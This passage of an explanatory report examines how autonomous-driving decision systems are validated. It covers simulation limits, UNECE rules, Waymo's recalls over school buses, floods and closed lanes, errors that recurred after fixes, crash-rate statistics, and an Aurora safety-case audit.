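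Learning the simulator from data makes its limits harder to state. The table of four outcomes used a driver with an explicit reaction time, so a tester could change it from 1.15 to 2 seconds and see whether the verdict changed. A world model, which is learned from data, has no such number to adjust. A tester can only compare the model's traffic with recordings kept out of training, for instance on how hard drivers brake when somebody cuts in. For rare events, there may be too few recordings to compare.

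The planner and the world model may also share gaps in what they have learned if developers train both on recordings from the same fleet. If these recordings contain hardly any motorcycles riding between lanes, the planner learns little about them and the world model rarely produces any. The planner can then pass the simulated tests because the situation rarely arises in them.

Waymo also uses a learned system, the Waymo Critic, to judge the results. It looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. People couldn't review that much driving, so an automated test oracle is the only practical option. Waymo argues that without a discerning critic the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic is itself a Waymo product, and the company's description gives no figures for how many bad decisions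 it misses.

### What the UN rules ask about a simulator's limits

The UN rules voted on in June 2026 let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. That month, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed a new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the simulator and the programs that prepare its inputs and evaluate its results. UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum. Its proposal was an informal document, so the adopted wording may differ.

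A useful statement of limitations for the lane-change policy might be, "We compared the model of following drivers with recordings at closing speeds of up to 12 m/s on dry roads." An assessor could then set aside every test at 16 m/s or in rain. The statement "simulated drivers may differ from real ones" would be true of any simulator, so an assessor could not use it to decide which tests to set aside.

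The same proposal clarifies that certain track-test requirements apply when someone conducts or requires such tests, which implies that not every approval involves a track test. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* is due to give more detail on simulators. It adds explanations and examples to the legal text and includes a framework for judging a simulator's credibility. Because the rules rely little on strict pass/fail criteria, manufacturers will probably have to propose their own limits on how far simulator results may differ from road results.

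### Wrong decisions in Waymo's fleet

Monitoring in service has already revealed errors that earlier tests did not. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles must file a report with NHTSA, which publishes it. The descriptions in these reports are therefore the manufacturer's own. The table lists Waymo's recalls over driving decisions from December 2025 to November 2026:

| Situation | Vehicles recalled | What vehicles did | What Waymo changed |
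|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Staying put now takes priority over clearing the way for the bus |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Detected water and slowed, but did not stop | No driving where and when floods are likely, as an interim measure |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Drove into closed lanes at speed | Better recognition, higher priority for these zones, lower speed |
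| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Drove into closed lanes again | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped as directed | Software update |

The recall figures include every car that had the software, but only a few of these cars behaved incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 2024, which followed minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

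The school-bus case is the best documented. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's system had long contained a feature that keeps the vehicle from obstructing buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that release, the system sometimes classified a vehicle that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the vehicle drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

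The flood recall followed a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo withdrew its cars from such roads when flooding was likely. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the policy unchanged while Waymo worked on a final remedy.

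NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in construction zones. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles on 18 May drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

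### Did the decision component cause these errors?

Waymo did not state in its school-bus, flood or construction recall reports whether the faulty behaviour came from a learned part of the system or a programmed rule. It left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three.

The flood report comes closest to identifying the decision component as the cause, because the vehicle had detected the water before it made the wrong choice. But "potentially" too deep may mean that the perception system reported a low probability that the water was too deep, and slowing down is a reasonable response to a low probability.

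In the school-bus case, Waymo changed the prediction step, which led to a wrong decision. The remedy then changed the priorities in the decision. Tested on its own, the new prediction method might have performed better on average than the old one. The error appeared only in combination with a feature that nobody had changed, so a change to one learned part makes old test results for the others less useful.

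Waymo writes that its vehicles entered the construction zones because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. These explanations call for different tests, because missing the cones is a perception problem, while seeing them and still driving between them is a planning problem. The report doesn't explain why Waymo did not separate the two, but one reason may be that it trains perception and planning together.

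The recall over police signals suggests a problem at least partly with perception. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would remember the officer's instruction while the view was blocked.

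NHTSA is investigating a collision in which a Waymo vehicle may have broken no rule. According to the agency, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and the vehicle hit the child, causing minor injuries. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, on the news aggregator Head Topics, gives the vehicle's speed as about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NHTSA is examining whether the vehicle was careful enough for a school street at drop-off time, which neither a collision check nor a speed-limit check can determine.

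### Errors that came back after the fix

Waymo installed the school-bus remedy in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what NHTSA's recall report calls "successful validation". A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the remedy was installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

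The later incidents may have different causes from the first ones. NHTSA wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Head Topics describes a January 2026 case in which a vehicle stopped for a bus, then drove on after a remote human assistant gave it wrong information. If that is accurate, a better policy alone would not have prevented the incident. The NTSB, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, is also looking into the school-bus incidents.

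Incidents involving closed freeway lanes also continued after the June update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight new incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. In a separate event, a Waymo vehicle drove onto the shoulder to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

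These recurrences show that a developer with tens of billions of simulated miles could complete its validation and still meet the same kind of error on the road months later. They do not prove that Waymo's simulator was wrong, because the company does not say whether it validated the remedies in simulation, on a track or on the road. Nor does it say how many construction zones its vehicles passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether incidents became rarer after June.

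### A low crash rate and a repeated error

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo data from 170 million driverless miles, the company's vehicles are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. That corresponds to about 92% fewer such crashes. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

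Waymo produced both figures and chose the comparison group, which it describes as statistically comparable human benchmarks. The choice matters because human crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, and between day and night. These differences would have to be very large to explain a factor of 13, so the figures are good evidence that the fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers on the roads it uses. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because 170 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably.

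The school-bus error had no effect on these figures because it caused no collision, and it was also rare per mile. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes an NHTSA estimate that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, which makes one citation per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus. If a vehicle met a stopped school bus once in 20,000 miles, the fleet had about 700 such encounters and received a citation in 1.7% of them. The true share of violations is probably higher, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations, though some may fall outside those seven weeks.

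The same arithmetic applies to errors that do cause crashes. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles everywhere, and an automated fleet has 0.05 except where a lane is closed. Closed lanes make up one mile in 10,000, and there the fleet's crash rate is 100 times the human rate. They add 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 crashes per million miles, for a total of 0.06. The fleet still has 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but it is far more dangerous than they are to people working in the closed lanes.

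Human drivers' mistakes also tend to be independent of each other, while every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software. When seven Waymo vehicles drove into closed lanes on one day, they probably shared a weakness, and the next vehicle to arrive would have had it too. An average over past miles also assumes a similar mix of situations in the future. A fleet that moves from city streets to freeways, or into a region with more floods, will more often encounter situations it handles badly.

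### What an independent audit checked

Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a safety case, so some companies invite an auditor to review it. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* reports on one of the first such audits to cover a whole safety case. Aurora runs driverless lorries in Texas. Edge Case, an engineering firm specialising in the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months examining the structure of Aurora's argument and a representative sample of the evidence, comparing both with NHTSA guidance and standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

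This finding concerns the quality of the argument and its upkeep. An auditor who reads a sample of test reports can notice that no test supports a claim, or that the reports omit a simulator's limits. The auditor would have to run new tests or find the failure in the sampled data to discover that a planner drives on too early at school buses. Trucknews's list of standards, which may be incomplete, does not include ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, the two that deal most directly with a learned planner that works as designed but still makes bad decisions.

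The article does not say who paid for the audit, but it discloses that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. According to Aurora, he had no part in choosing the project or in reviewing or influencing its findings. Readers still have good reason to give this audit less weight than one by a firm without such ties, especially as the published conclusion names no weakness that Aurora had to correct.
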